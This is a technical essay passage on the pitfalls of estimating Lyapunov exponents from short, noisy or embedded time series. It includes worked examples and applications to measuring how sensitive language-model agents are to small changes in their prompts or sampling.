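In tests by Wolf and colleagues, the number of points needed rose quickly with D. They got within 5% of the true exponent with 128 points for the Hénon map and 1,024 for the Rössler system. To get within 10%, they used 8,192 points for a system with D ≈ 3 and 65,536 for one with D ≈ 3.6. All of these systems were simulated without added noise, and their true exponents were known.

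Methods that fit one model to all the data can work with far fewer observations than the bound requires, because the bound applies only to methods that learn about each state from its neighbours. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) estimates that delay-embedding methods would need 10¹⁴ samples or more to find even the largest exponent of a 20-variable Lorenz 96 system. The paper's learned model recovered a large part of the full set of exponents from about 100,000 samples.

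The Hénon map shows how assuming the form of a rule reduces the number of observations needed. In delay coordinates, its rule is a quadratic in two successive values, and a general quadratic in two variables has six coefficients. Eight successive measurements without noise supply six equations, normally enough to determine the rule exactly. The analyst can then run the fitted map for a million steps and compute the exponent as precisely as they like. But this works only if they assumed the right kind of formula. If the real rule had a cubic term, they could still solve the six equations and compute a precise exponent, but it would describe a different system.

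### What the convergence proof guarantees

More flexible models assume less. Ellner and colleagues proved that estimates from such models converge, but how much this helps depends on the conditions and the speed of convergence. *Estimating Lyapunov Exponents with Nonparametric Regression* (McCaffrey, Ellner and colleagues, 1990) sets out both in detail.

The estimated derivatives must approach the true ones as N grows. The system must also have a single long-run distribution of states, and one run must eventually sample all of it.

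They call the rate they could prove "quite slow". The estimate multiplies M derivative matrices together, and each matrix contains a small error. The proof must allow for the worst case, in which later steps amplify each error as strongly as the system ever does. To keep the total error small in that case, M can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of observations, N. Doubling M therefore requires squaring N, for example from a thousand observations to a million.

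McCaffrey and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, since errors normally grow at the average rate, and they conjecture that the estimate converges much faster. They tested the conjecture by repeatedly adding random errors to the derivatives of the Hénon map. The conjectured bound was well above the average error and mostly above the 95th percentile, but the largest error was about ten times the 95th percentile. Someone with a single record cannot tell whether it is one of the rare records with a very large error.

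Later work derived the statistical distribution of such estimates, and *Nonparametric Neural Network Estimation of Lyapunov Exponents* builds a direct test for chaos on the neural-network version. Like the convergence proof, these results describe what happens as N grows, so they don't establish whether a few hundred observations are enough.

### Scatter that perfect data don't remove

Even an analyst who knows every derivative along the run exactly still faces the scatter of finite-time exponents between starting points.

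For the logistic map, this scatter shrinks as 1/n, which is unusually fast, so the map makes the scatter look less serious than it usually is. Theiler and Smith (1995), in *Anomalous convergence of Lyapunov exponent estimates*, attribute the fast convergence to a change of variable that turns the map into one with constant slope.

A lopsided tent map is more typical. Its rule is

x → 5x, if x is at most 0.2
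x → (1 − x)/0.8, if x is above 0.2

The steep branch multiplies small gaps by 5, and the shallow branch multiplies them by 1.25. Over a long run, the values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The map therefore spends 20% of its steps on the steep branch, and which branch it visits next doesn't depend on which ones it visited before. The exponent is

λ = 0.2 · ln 5 + 0.8 · ln 1.25 ≈ 0.50

and the standard deviation of the growth in a single step is

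σ = √(0.2 · 0.8) · (ln 5 − ln 1.25) ≈ 0.55

The standard deviation of a single step, σ, is larger than the exponent. Because the steps are independent, the standard error after n steps is σ/√n. After 20 steps it is 0.12, so about 95% of 20-step estimates fall between 0.26 and 0.74. For an initial difference of one thousandth of the full range, an estimate of 0.26 implies a prediction horizon of about 27 steps and an estimate of 0.74 implies about 9, while the true horizon is 14. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 123 steps, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,100. Anteneodo's formula for the logistic map gives a standard deviation of only 0.01 at 123 steps.

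Very short runs also produce asymmetric errors. About a third of five-step runs never reach the steep branch, and these all give an estimate of 0.22, less than half the true value.

In most systems successive steps are not independent, and if steps with strong stretching tend to cluster, the scatter shrinks even more slowly. *The bootstrap and Lyapunov exponents in deterministic chaos* (Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths, 1999) reports finite-time exponents computed from exact derivatives for the Hénon map and the Ikeda map, another two-variable test system. After 200 steps, the spread between starting points was still more than 10% of the average. After 65,536 steps, three starting points gave values that differed by about 0.5% for the Hénon map and 1.5% for the Ikeda map.

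An error bar for a single run is hard to get. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the result varies. Ziehmann and colleagues show that it fails when it redraws the derivative matrices in random order, because their product depends on the order. For the Ikeda map, reshuffled runs of 65,536 steps gave exponents of about 0.50 bits per step, while runs in the correct order gave about 0.73. The reshuffled values agreed closely with one another, so the bootstrap would have given a small error bar around the wrong value.

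### What many short runs can replace

Restarts remove the need for close returns, so the (1/r)^D requirement no longer applies. For a ten-dimensional system, the estimate then needs enough pairs of runs to average out the scatter, instead of a record of more than ten billion points.

In the lopsided tent map, the distance between two trajectories that start one thousandth of the range apart stops growing after about 14 steps. Nine such pairs provide 126 steps of growth, which reduces the standard error to 0.05. This is as precise as one unbroken run of 126 steps with known derivatives, provided that the pairs' starting points follow the map's long-run distribution.

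That proviso is easy to violate. The lopsided tent map has a fixed point on its shallow branch, at x ≈ 0.556, where the map's output equals its input. A run that starts within 0.01 of this point stays on the shallow branch for at least 16 steps. If the analyst starts every 14-step pair there, every pair gives 0.22, so nine thousand pairs produce an estimate of 0.22 with a tiny standard error, even though the true exponent is 0.50.

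Tests of agents often have this weakness, because each run begins with a fresh conversation and the same task. Their average describes the first few messages. Measuring how sensitive the agent is at message 500 requires letting it run that far, saving its state, and launching pairs from that point.

Short records can also help an analyst who can't create pairs but has many logs. *How to extract Lyapunov exponents from short and noisy time series* describes a way to join several short series so that an existing algorithm can process them together. Pooling fills the attractor faster, but each log yields fewer usable vectors than it has entries. For example, a log of 20 entries yields only 12 if the analyst uses delay vectors of five successive entries and follows each for four steps. The logs must also come from the same system under the same conditions, or neighbours from different logs will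 separate because they follow different rules.

Averaging over many short runs reduces the random scatter in an estimate but not the bias that comes from the runs being short. In systems with several variables, the fastest possible growth over a few steps is usually faster than the long-run rate. McCaffrey and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that this bias shrinks as 1/M for runs of M steps, whereas the scatter shrinks as 1/√M.

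A system with two variables shows how misleading this can be:

x → 0.5x + 10y
y → 0.5y

Both variables eventually decay, and the exponent is ln ½, or about −0.69. But suppose two runs start with the same x and slightly different values of y. After one step, the distance between them is ten times its initial value. After five steps it is still about three times its initial value, which corresponds to a finite-time exponent of 0.23. The distance is smaller than at the start only from the eighth step onwards. A thousand five-step pairs that start this way all give 0.23, even though the system is stable.

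Longer runs solve the problem in this example because the distance between paired runs never saturates. In a chaotic system, a pair is useful only until its distance saturates, and with a black-box agent, how long that takes depends on the smallest edit available. If the early, atypical growth lasts until saturation, the measured slope isn't the exponent, no matter how many pairs the analyst runs.

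## What does noise do to the estimate?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated records without noise. Wolf and colleagues write that experimental data inevitably contain noise, from fluctuations in the environment and from limited resolution. Limited resolution causes errors in the record without changing the system's path, so it counts as measurement noise. A fluctuation that changes the state of the system itself is dynamical noise, and it affects every later state.

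An agent can have both measurement noise and dynamical noise. Measurement noise occurs when a second model scores the agent's messages and gives the same message slightly different scores on different occasions. When the agent's own model picks a token at random, the noise is dynamical because the token goes into the context.

### Errors in the record

Suppose each reading carries an independent error with standard deviation σ. Two readings of the same state then typically differ by √2·σ, which is the noise floor. Two states a true distance d apart have a typical measured distance of √(d² + 2σ²), so growth in d is undetectable while d is far below the floor.

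The effect on the slope depends on how the analyst got the pairs. In the tent-shaped version of the logistic map, every step doubles a small gap, and the exponent is 0.69. Suppose σ is 0.01. One analyst can restart the system and launches pairs 0.001 apart. Another has only a noisy record and picks pairs whose readings differ by 0.002.

| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Fitted slope |
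|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched pairs, true distance | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.69 |
| Launched pairs, measured distance | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.09 |
| Pairs found by search, measured distance | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 1.08 |

The launched pairs spend the first few steps below the noise floor, so the system looks almost neutral. The search, by contrast, overestimates the growth. Most of the pairs it finds look close only because measurement errors happened to cancel the true gap, which is typically about 0.014. One step later, the true gap has doubled and the readings have new errors, so the measured distance grows sixteenfold.

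Fitting later steps mostly corrects both estimates. The launched pairs give 0.67 over steps 5 to 8, and the pairs found by search give 0.66 if the fit leaves out the starting point. But curves from clean data can also start steeply, so an analyst who doesn't know σ can't be sure that a steep start comes from noise.

Starting later also leaves less room for the separation between neighbours to grow. In the neighbour-selection work mentioned above, Ko and colleagues accept only neighbours more than eight times the noise level apart. If the noise is 1% of the attractor's size, these pairs start about 8% of that size apart, and their separation can grow about twelvefold. With 5% noise, they start at 40% and can grow only two and a half times. A ten-dimensional attractor sampled with 10,000 clean points leaves equally little room, but when noise sets the limit, collecting more points doesn't help.

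### How much noise the methods tolerate

Paluš (1995), in *Coarse-grained entropy rates for characterization of complex time series*, tested how noise affects estimates on the baker map, a two-variable system whose exponent can be calculated from a formula. He chose three parameter settings, with exponents of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61, generated ten series of 1,024 points for each, and added Gaussian noise. He then checked whether the estimates could tell the three settings apart, which is easier than getting the values right.

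Wolf and colleagues' algorithm separated the settings well on clean data, less well when the standard deviation of the noise was 30% of that of the clean series, and even less well at 50%. A Jacobian method, which estimates derivatives from local fits, failed completely at 50%.

Errors in the current reading flatten a local line fitted to predict the next reading. If the true states in a neighbourhood have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, the fitted slope is roughly the true slope times s²/(s² + σ²). When s equals σ, a true slope of 2 is estimated as about 1, so a map that doubles every gap between states appears to leave gaps unchanged. Larger neighbourhoods reduce this error, but a straight line may not fit the map across them.

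Paluš's alternative, the coarse-grained entropy rate, measures how quickly the current value stops carrying information about later ones. It separated the three settings less sharply than the exponent on clean data, about equally well at 30% noise and better at 50%. It took 38 seconds to compute, compared with 793 for the exponents. Noise raises its values but didn't change their order in his tests. Knowing the order may be enough to compare recordings made under the same conditions, as in attempts at seizure prediction, but the entropy rate doesn't give a prediction horizon.

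*Chaotic Measures and Real-World Systems* (Paluš, 1998), a follow-up by the same author, found that exponents estimated at small distances could not distinguish different chaotic series with added noise. Exponents estimated at larger distances could, but they depended on broad statistical properties of the series and gave the same information as its autocorrelation, the correlation between values a fixed time apart. Anyone who has to use larger distances may as well compute the autocorrelation, which is simpler and doesn't suggest that the system is chaotic.

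Some newer methods remain fairly accurate at modest noise levels. Velichko and colleagues added noise to 10,000-point series from the logistic map and compared their forecast-based estimates with the exponents of the noise-free map. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, where the noise is about 3% as large as the signal, the estimates explained about 90% of the variation in the positive exponents. At 40 decibels (1%) and above, they explained at least 95%. However, the signal in this ratio includes the map's average level, and relative to the map's fluctuations alone, the noise at 30 decibels is closer to 6%.

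One of the short-record methods mentioned above, from *Estimating the Lyapunov-exponent spectrum from short time series of low precision*, also worked on coarse readings, with a precision of only 0.1 or 0.01. Mehdizadeh (2018), in *A Robust Method to Estimate the Largest Lyapunov Exponent of Noisy Signals*, modifies Rosenstein's algorithm to follow up to 30 neighbours of each point instead of one, and compares this with filtering the data first. The test data came from the Lorenz system, a simulated walker and people walking. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the random part of the error but does not lower the noise floor.

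*Testing for Chaos in Deterministic Systems with Noise* detects chaos without using the divergence curve. Its test multiplies the readings by a regularly oscillating factor and adds them up. The running total normally stays bounded for a regular system and wanders like a random walk for a chaotic one. Because the total is linear in the data, measurement noise disturbs it far less than it disturbed an earlier version of the test. But independent random numbers also make the total wander, so the test is useful only for systems already known to be mostly deterministic, which an agent that samples its tokens is not.

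### Random draws inside the system

A system with dynamical noise can still have an exponent. *Existence of multiple noise-induced transitions in a Lasota-Mackey map* (2021) gives the definition for one variable. The state follows

xₙ₊₁ = T(xₙ) + ξₙ

where ξₙ is a fresh random number at each step. Fix one sequence of these numbers, and the exponent is the long-run average of ln|T′(xₙ)| along the resulting path. This is the formula for a deterministic system, applied to a noisy path. It describes two nearby runs that receive the same random draws, since the draws cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. The noise can still change the exponent by changing which states the path visits.

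Runs with independent draws behave differently even in the simplest stable system,

x → 0.9x + noise

If two runs use the same random draws, the gap between them is multiplied by 0.9 at every step, so the exponent is ln 0.9, or about −0.105.

If the two runs get separate noise draws, each with standard deviation σ, and start from the same x, they are typically √2·σ apart after one step. Each later step shrinks the existing gap by 10% and adds a new random difference. In units of √2·σ, the typical distances over the first five steps are 1, 1.35, 1.57, 1.73 and 1.85. Between steps 1 and 5, the logarithm of the distance rises by an average of about 0.154 per step. Someone who expected exponential growth could read this as a positive exponent, although the system damps every disturbance.

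Weaker noise wouldn't help, because σ cancels out of the slope. The curve's successive slopes fall from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, which is a sign that the growth isn't exponential, since exponential growth would keep them equal. But with a few dozen pairs and a distance measure of uncertain quality, that bend is easy to mistake for chaos followed by saturation.

Loreto, Paladin and Vulpiani, in *On the concept of complexity in random dynamical systems*, made the separation under independent draws into a quantity of its own. Start two runs a distance δ₀ apart, give them separate noise, and record how long they take to exceed a tolerance Δ. Reset the distance to δ₀, repeat, and call the average time τ. Their rate is

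K = ln(Δ/δ₀) / τ

Without noise, K equals the Lyapunov exponent if the exponent is positive. With noise, K is related to the number of bits per step a receiver would need to follow the trajectory to within Δ.

K can be positive when the exponent is negative. One of their examples is a particle pushed by random forces in a landscape with two valleys. Two particles that receive the same pushes converge, but two that receive different pushes end up in different valleys after a time that grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise's strength. They stress that a negative exponent makes such a process predictable only to someone who knows the noise.

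The gap between the two quantities can be large when a system alternates between long unstable and stable stretches. Suppose small differences grow at 0.5 per step for 20 steps and then shrink at 0.7 per step for 20 steps. The exponent is −0.1. Without noise, a difference would shrink about a millionfold in each stable stretch. But if the noise is a thousandth of Δ, it keeps the difference from falling much below that level, so the stable stretches can't offset all the growth in the unstable ones. Loreto and colleagues show that K approaches the average rate over all steps with negative rates counted as zero, which is 0.25 here.

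They also point out that the algorithm of Wolf and colleagues, applied to noisy experimental data, measures separation under independent draws of the noise, because the neighbours it finds come from different times in the record, each with its own noise. They cite a study in which this algorithm gave a positive exponent for a noisy one-variable system, although a numerical calculation with shared noise gives a negative one.

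### Can the shared-noise exponent be recovered?

The shared-noise exponent can sometimes be estimated from noisy data. The convergence proof by Ellner and colleagues allows for random shocks at every step, so Loreto and colleagues' claim that extracting the exponent from experimental data is "practically impossible" is too strong as a general statement. For the system x → 0.9x + noise, we can estimate the exponent by plotting each value against the one before and fitting a line. The noise scatters the points around the line but doesn't tilt it, so with enough data the slope approaches 0.9 and the estimated exponent approaches ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105.

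The proof relies on the noise being a random amount added to a predictable next state. Without that condition, the output may simply not contain the exponent. Consider two systems whose state is a number between 0 and 1:

x → x + ξ, keeping only the fractional part
x → 2x + ξ, keeping only the fractional part

Each ξ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so in both systems the next value is equally likely to fall anywhere, whatever x was. Both therefore produce a series of independent, uniformly distributed numbers. But two runs with shared draws stay the same distance apart in one system, which has an exponent of 0, and double their distance at every step in the other, which has an exponent of ln 2. An analyst could not tell from the outputs which system produced them, however long the record.

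Token sampling is closer to this case than to added noise. A common way to sample is to draw a random number between 0 and 1, lay the tokens' probabilities end to end, and pick the token whose interval contains the number. Suppose one run gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a slightly disturbed run gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If both runs use the same random number and the tokens are in that order, they pick different tokens 5% of the time. If C is placed between A and B, they differ 10% of the time. The separation of the paired runs therefore depends on an arbitrary detail of the sampling program, even though the model's output probabilities are the same in both cases.

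A single differing token can also matter more than gradual growth. Loreto and colleagues discuss sandpile models, in which a site that exceeds a threshold topples and passes its load to its neighbours. The exponent of these models is strictly negative, so two nearly identical piles that receive the same grains usually grow more alike. But if a site topples in only one pile, even a tiny difference between the piles becomes large in a single step. The exponent doesn't capture such jumps because it describes only infinitesimal differences.

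### Repeated calls without a fixed seed

A sampling program generates its draws from a starting number called the seed. If the caller can't fix the seed, each call to a sampled model gets independent draws, so two runs from the same prompt will separate. The distance between them may grow for several messages even if the model damps every small disturbance.

That separation is still worth measuring because it gives an operator, who can't avoid the randomness, a rough idea of how soon one run is no longer useful for predicting another. But it doesn't show whether small changes in the prompt grow, and calling its slope a Lyapunov exponent wrongly suggests that it does.

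One remedy is to run some pairs of runs from identical prompts as a baseline, run others from slightly different prompts, and compare the two divergence curves. This works exactly in the system x → 0.9x + noise, where the mean squared distance is the sum of a part due to the initial difference and a part due to the noise. Subtracting the baseline leaves the first part, which shrinks at the right rate.

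The subtraction takes many runs, however. If the pairs start a distance σ apart, then after five steps the initial difference contributes 0.35σ² to the mean squared distance and the noise contributes 6.9σ². With normally distributed noise, it takes about 6,500 pairs of each type for the contribution of the initial difference to be twice its standard error. In a nonlinear system the two contributions don't simply add, so even with that many pairs the subtraction would give only an approximation.

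### Growth at a stated distance

The exponent concerns infinitesimal distances, which noise makes inaccessible. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent describes growth at a distance that the analyst chooses. Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues (2000), in *Chaos or Noise*, compute it as follows:

1. Choose a series of increasing distances, each r times the previous one. Typical values of r are 2 and √2.
2. Start two runs much closer together than the smallest of these distances, so that their separation has time to turn towards the fastest-growing direction.
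3. Record how long the separation takes to grow from each distance ε to the next.
4. Repeat many times and average the times for each ε.

The finite-size exponent is then

λ(ε) = ln r / (average time to grow from ε to rε)

In systems that move in steps, the separation usually overshoots the next distance, so the estimate uses the average logarithm of the actual growth instead of ln r. If the ordinary exponent is positive, λ(ε) approaches it as ε goes to zero. If the ordinary exponent is negative, this procedure gives zero, so it can't measure how stable the system is.

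Although the ordinary exponent doesn't depend on how one measures distance in a system with finitely many variables, Cencini and colleagues note that the finite-size exponent may, because it uses finite distances. Two sentence-embedding models could therefore give different finite-size exponents for the same agent without either being wrong.

The finite-size exponent also shows that chaos and noise are hard to tell apart at limited resolution. Cencini and colleagues compare a chaotic map with a noisy one that would be regular without its noise. In the version described in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, the chaotic map stretches the gap between nearby points by a factor of 2.4 at each step, so its exponent is ln 2.4, or about 0.88. The noisy map replaces the chaotic map's straight lines with a staircase of 10,000 short segments, each with a slope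 of 0.9, and adds noise of size 0.0001.

Two states on the same segment of the staircase move closer together. But the noise soon moves them onto different segments, and the gap then grows at nearly the same rate as in the chaotic map, because the staircase has the same overall slope. With independent noise in the two runs, the finite-size exponents of the two maps differ noticeably only at distances below 0.0001.

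Cencini and colleagues conclude that one should call a signal chaotic or random only on a particular range of scales. On this definition, both maps are chaotic between the noise level and distances of about 1. Above 1, both spread like a random walk, and λ(ε) falls as 1/ε². They think finite data usually can't settle whether the underlying system is deterministic. Their definition fits what an analyst can observe, and under it anyone who reports an exponent has to state the distance at which it holds.

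Pierre Gaspard and colleagues recorded about 150,000 positions of a particle in Brownian motion, the jittering of a small particle in a liquid, and concluded that the molecules around it move chaotically. Cencini and colleagues reply that the measured pattern would look the same for a chaotic system, a regular system with noise, pure randomness, or a large set of coupled oscillators with no chaos at all. The conclusion followed only because Gaspard's team had assumed a deterministic system. Another group estimated that ruling out one non-chaotic alternative would take at least 10³⁴ data points.

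Even where a deterministic signal does exist, a record may be too short to reveal it. Cencini and colleagues give a bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest distances at which determinism is visible:

ratio ≤ (N · e^(−mτh))^(1/D)

N is the number of points, m the embedding dimension, τ the delay, D the attractor's dimension and h the entropy rate, which measures how fast the system produces new information. For example, a log might contain 200 messages from a system with D = 5 and h = 0.69 per message. The embedding dimension has to exceed D, so this example uses m = 6, with a delay of one message. The ratio is then at most 1.26, so determinism could show up only over a range of distances that spans less than one doubling.

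### Changing the offset

Noise also affects analysts who can restart a system exactly and choose how far apart the two runs start. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, estimates exponents for language models with open weights by feeding their continuous output back as input. He runs a twin trajectory at a small offset ε and rescales the distance to ε after every step. Both trajectories carry numerical noise of relative size σ. In his simple model of this noise, the estimate comes out at about

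max{ λ, ln(√2·σ/ε) }

If the offset is well above the noise, the logarithm is negative and the estimate is usually just λ. If the offset is below the noise, the distance jumps to the noise floor at every step, and the rescaling records that jump as growth.

Suppose the true exponent is −0.1 and σ is 10⁻⁷. An offset of 10⁻⁶ gives the correct estimate of −0.1, but an offset of 10⁻⁸ gives +2.6, and 10⁻¹⁰ gives +7.3. Shrinking the offset to get closer to the infinitesimal limit therefore makes a stable system appear very chaotic.

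The formula implies that varying the offset can help tell a real exponent from noise. A real exponent stays the same over a range of offsets, while an estimate produced by noise rises by one each time the offset shrinks by a factor of e. Jones calls the noise model a heuristic, because rounding can also suppress separation or push a run towards a different attractor. He adds a comparison with derivatives calculated directly from the network. But the noise model did account for some false positive exponents in his early runs on large models.

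An outside observer can't compute those derivatives or rescale the distance after each step, but can start pairs of runs whose prompts differ by small or large edits. If small differences grow exponentially, a smaller initial difference takes longer to reach any given distance. At an exponent of 0.05 per message, halving the initial difference should delay the distance curve by about 14 messages. If noise drives the separation, the curves for small and large edits coincide.

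An outside observer can't easily tell whether one prompt edit is half the size of another inside the model. Repeating the prompt unchanged avoids that problem, because the edit then has size zero. If runs from identical prompts separate as fast as runs from edited ones, the divergence curve gives no evidence that the agent amplifies small changes.

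## Why do the methods report chaos where there is none?

Noisy readings are only one cause of false exponents. An analyst can also get a positive exponent by rebuilding the state in more dimensions than the system has, or by analysing data from a random process. The programs don't warn about either problem.

### Exponents created by the embedding

Delay vectors often need more entries than the system has variables, and a Jacobian method returns one exponent for each entry. The extra exponents, called spurious exponents, come from the reconstruction rather than the system.

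The methods can report exponents that the system doesn't have, even from perfect data. Suppose a system's state is an angle that doubles at every step. Its only exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose also that the record gives each state as a point on a circle of radius 1, so the reconstruction has two dimensions. Near the point (1, 0), a small angle p corresponds to the position (1 − p²/2, p). One step later, the position is (1 − 2p², 2p). The vertical offset from (1, 0) has doubled, while the horizontal offset has quadrupled.

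A linear fit to such neighbours gives both growth factors, so the program outputs exponents of ln 2 and ln 4, or 0.69 and 1.39. But the horizontal offset comes only from the curvature of the circle. The system has no states off the circle, so the second exponent, the larger of the two, describes a kind of separation that can't happen.

*Spurious Lyapunov Exponents in Attractor Reconstruction* (Sauer, Tempkin and Yorke, 1998) gives formulas for the extra exponents that reconstruction produces when noise is low. A one-variable map with exponent λ, reconstructed in m dimensions, has exponents λ, 2λ, 3λ, up to mλ. For the logistic map with three delays, these are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. An analyst who took the largest would conclude that an error of one millionth grows to fill the whole range in about 7 steps, when it takes 20. For a two-variable system in five dimensions, the extra exponents are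 the sums of two true ones, including each true one added to itself. The Hénon map has true exponents of about 0.42 and −1.62, so the extra ones are 0.84, −1.20 and −3.24.

These exact values seldom appear in real data. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (Bradley and Kantz, 2015) explains that the distances at which they would appear are usually inaccessible. On the circle, neighbours within 0.05 of a point lie at most 0.00125 off the tangent line. If the readings contain errors of 0.001, the fit flattens perpendicular to that line, so the growth factor drops from 4 to about 0.5 and the spurious exponent from 1.39 to about −0.7.

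The methods can report a positive exponent even for a stable system, although the formulas might suggest otherwise, since sums of negative exponents are negative. *The Identification of Spurious Lyapunov Exponents in Jacobian Algorithms* (Gençay and Dechert, 1996) shows this with a two-variable system observed through the sum of its variables. Rebuilding the system in three dimensions gives a family of rules that all fit the data perfectly, but whose third exponent can take any value.

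A smaller example works the same way. The stable system x → 0.5x produces the record 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. Two formulas predict every value exactly:

next = 0.5 · current
next = 2.5 · current − previous

The second formula also fits the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, which this system never produces. Taken on its own, the formula has exponents of −0.69 and +0.69. No record of the system, however long or precise, would contradict the formula.

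*Is the largest Lyapunov exponent preserved in embedded dynamics?* (Dechert and Gençay, 2000) concludes that embedding may not preserve the largest exponent. That is true of a rule fitted to the whole reconstructed space, but the distances between recorded points still grow at the true rate. Methods that follow those distances, such as those of Wolf, Rosenstein and Kantz, therefore avoid this problem. Models trained by machine learning still have it, because they also define a rule for states that never occur. *Geometric structure of ideal data-driven dynamical model using RfR method* (2026) accordingly separates the "actual" exponents of a learned model from its spurious ones.

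### Sorting the true exponents from the spurious

Gençay and Dechert recommend measuring directly how fast nearby vectors spread and using the result to identify the largest true exponent. How fast small areas grow then gives the sum of the two largest, and so on. The advice is sensible, but someone who needs only the largest exponent could use the direct method from the start.

Another check is to reverse the record in time and estimate the exponents again. Growth becomes shrinkage in the reversed record, so a true exponent changes sign. According to *Identification of True and Spurious Lyapunov Exponents from Time Series* (Parlitz, 1992), spurious exponents don't change sign. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) still presents this test as the way to identify spurious exponents.

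The check has two weaknesses. First, Gençay and Dechert point out that many chaotic maps can't run backwards. In the logistic map, for example, x and 1 − x lead to the same next value, so the next value doesn't determine the previous one. Second, the check can't reject the extra exponents given by the low-noise formulas. Run backwards, the Hénon map has exponents of −0.42 and 1.62, and the formulas give extra exponents of −0.84, 1.20 and 3.24. All five have changed sign, so the check would accept them all as true. It can therefore work only when the data are too poor for the formulas to apply.

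Many analysts instead vary the embedding dimension and keep the exponents that change little. *Examining the evolution of phase-space elements for C.elegans locomotion* (2025), a study of how a small worm moves, takes this approach because spurious exponents are usually negative and vary more with the dimension. It also states that no method identifies them reliably. With very clean data, this rule of thumb fails too, because the logistic map's spurious exponent of 1.39 appears in every embedding dimension from two upward.

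*The Lyapunov spectrum*, a page of the TISEAN manual, describes a cross-check that uses the attractor's dimension. Add up the exponents from the largest down for as long as the total stays at or above zero. If k exponents fit, then in most physical systems the dimension is

D = k + (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / |λₖ₊₁|

The two true exponents of the Hénon map give a dimension of 1 + 0.42/1.62 ≈ 1.26, which agrees with the known value. The five exponents from the larger reconstruction give about 3.04. The mismatch shows that some of the five are spurious, but not which ones. This check also requires enough data to estimate the dimension separately.

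Other proposals use the direction that belongs to each exponent at each point of the attractor. If the attractor doesn't extend in that direction, the exponent must be spurious. *The problem of spurious Lyapunov exponents in time series analysis* (Yang, Kantz and Radons, 2013) proposes using covariant Lyapunov vectors, which are directions that the dynamics carries along with the trajectory. Analysts can also prevent some spurious exponents by fitting only in the directions that the neighbours span. With noisy data, both remedies depend on distinguishing the attractor's thickness from the noise around it.

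### Positive exponents from random numbers

Random data cause a more basic problem, which also affects the direct methods. A search for neighbours selects pairs of values that happen to be close. If the values are independent, the two that follow are on average no closer than any other pair, so the distance jumps and the method records the jump as growth.

The size of this effect can be calculated for 1,000 independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with single values as the state. The nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 0.0005 away. One step later, the two points are on average a third of the range apart. The logarithm of their distance rises by an average of 6.7 in that step and doesn't rise any further, so an algorithm that replaces the neighbour every T steps gives an exponent of 6.7/T.

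A Jacobian method fails for a different reason. The 20 nearest neighbours of a point lie within an interval about 0.02 wide, while the values that follow them lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A line fitted to these points typically has a slope of around 11 or −11, even though the true slope is zero. The reported exponent is the average logarithm of the absolute values of these slopes.

| Method, applied to 1,000 random numbers | Setting | Reported exponent |
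|---|---|---|
| Following the nearest neighbour | new neighbour every step | 6.7 |
| | every 2 steps | 3.3 |
| | every 5 steps | 1.3 |
| | every 10 steps | 0.67 |
| Fitting local lines | 20 neighbours | 1.8 |
| | 40 neighbours | 0.7 |
| | 160 neighbours | −1.3 |

When the method picks a new nearest neighbour every ten steps, it gives random numbers almost the same exponent as the logistic map. More data make the result worse. With 10,000 random numbers, the estimated exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.90, because the nearest neighbours start even closer together.

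The table also shows that varying the number of neighbours can reveal the error. Going from 20 to 160 neighbours changed the largest exponent only from 0.32 to 0.28 for the laser recording described earlier, but from 1.8 to −1.3 for random numbers. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only one setting.

The effect also occurs in physical data. The intervals between gamma rays from radioactive cobalt are random, but a Jacobian method estimates a positive largest exponent for them. In higher embedding dimensions, the estimated exponents sum to a negative number, as expected for a chaotic system with friction.

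Correlated noise is harder to recognize because the distance keeps rising after the first jump. In the system x → 0.9x + noise, the mean squared distance between neighbours reaches half its final level after about three steps. With a coefficient of 0.99, this takes about 34 steps, which is long enough to fit a line to the rise.

In a random walk, where each step adds a new random number to the current value, the distance keeps growing with the square root of time. A line fitted to the logarithm of the distance has a slope of about 0.12 over the first ten steps and 0.03 over the next ten. The true exponent is zero, because two walks that share their random draws stay exactly the same distance apart.

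Time-series methods report positive exponents even for some deterministic systems without chaos. When two rhythms whose combined pattern never repeats drive a system, nearby trajectories may separate in some regions and converge in others. A time-series method measures the growth where they separate, but where they converge it measures roughly zero instead of the true negative rate, because small differences in the timing of the rhythms persist while other differences shrink. Averaging the positive and near-zero values gives a positive exponent.

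### Checking for a straight stretch

*Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, a review by Thomas Schreiber, traces many of these errors to the early algorithms, which adapted techniques for systems with known equations and assumed exponential separation. Schreiber considers it unwise to use these algorithms unless one already knows that the system is deterministic. He accepts the slope of a divergence curve as an exponent only if part of the curve is reasonably straight.

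Schreiber's example is a series of 2,000 intervals between the heartbeats of a healthy person. He pairs intervals that differ by less than 0.015 seconds and computes the curve of their separation in two to ten embedding dimensions. The pairs separate fast, but the curves soon level off and no part of them is convincingly straight. Any slope would depend heavily on the embedding dimension and the distances chosen. Schreiber adds that the pairs don't simply separate like a random walk either, so we can't tell what the process is from the failure to find chaos.

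Comparing embedding dimensions also helps to expose random data. For independent random numbers, the initial jump shrinks as the dimension rises, because close neighbours become rare. Among 1,000 points, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.0005 of the range away in one dimension but more than a tenth of the range away in five.

Independent random numbers clearly fail the check because their curve jumps once and then stays flat. Strongly correlated noise may pass if the record is short, because the bend in its curve is then easy to miss.

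### Surrogate data

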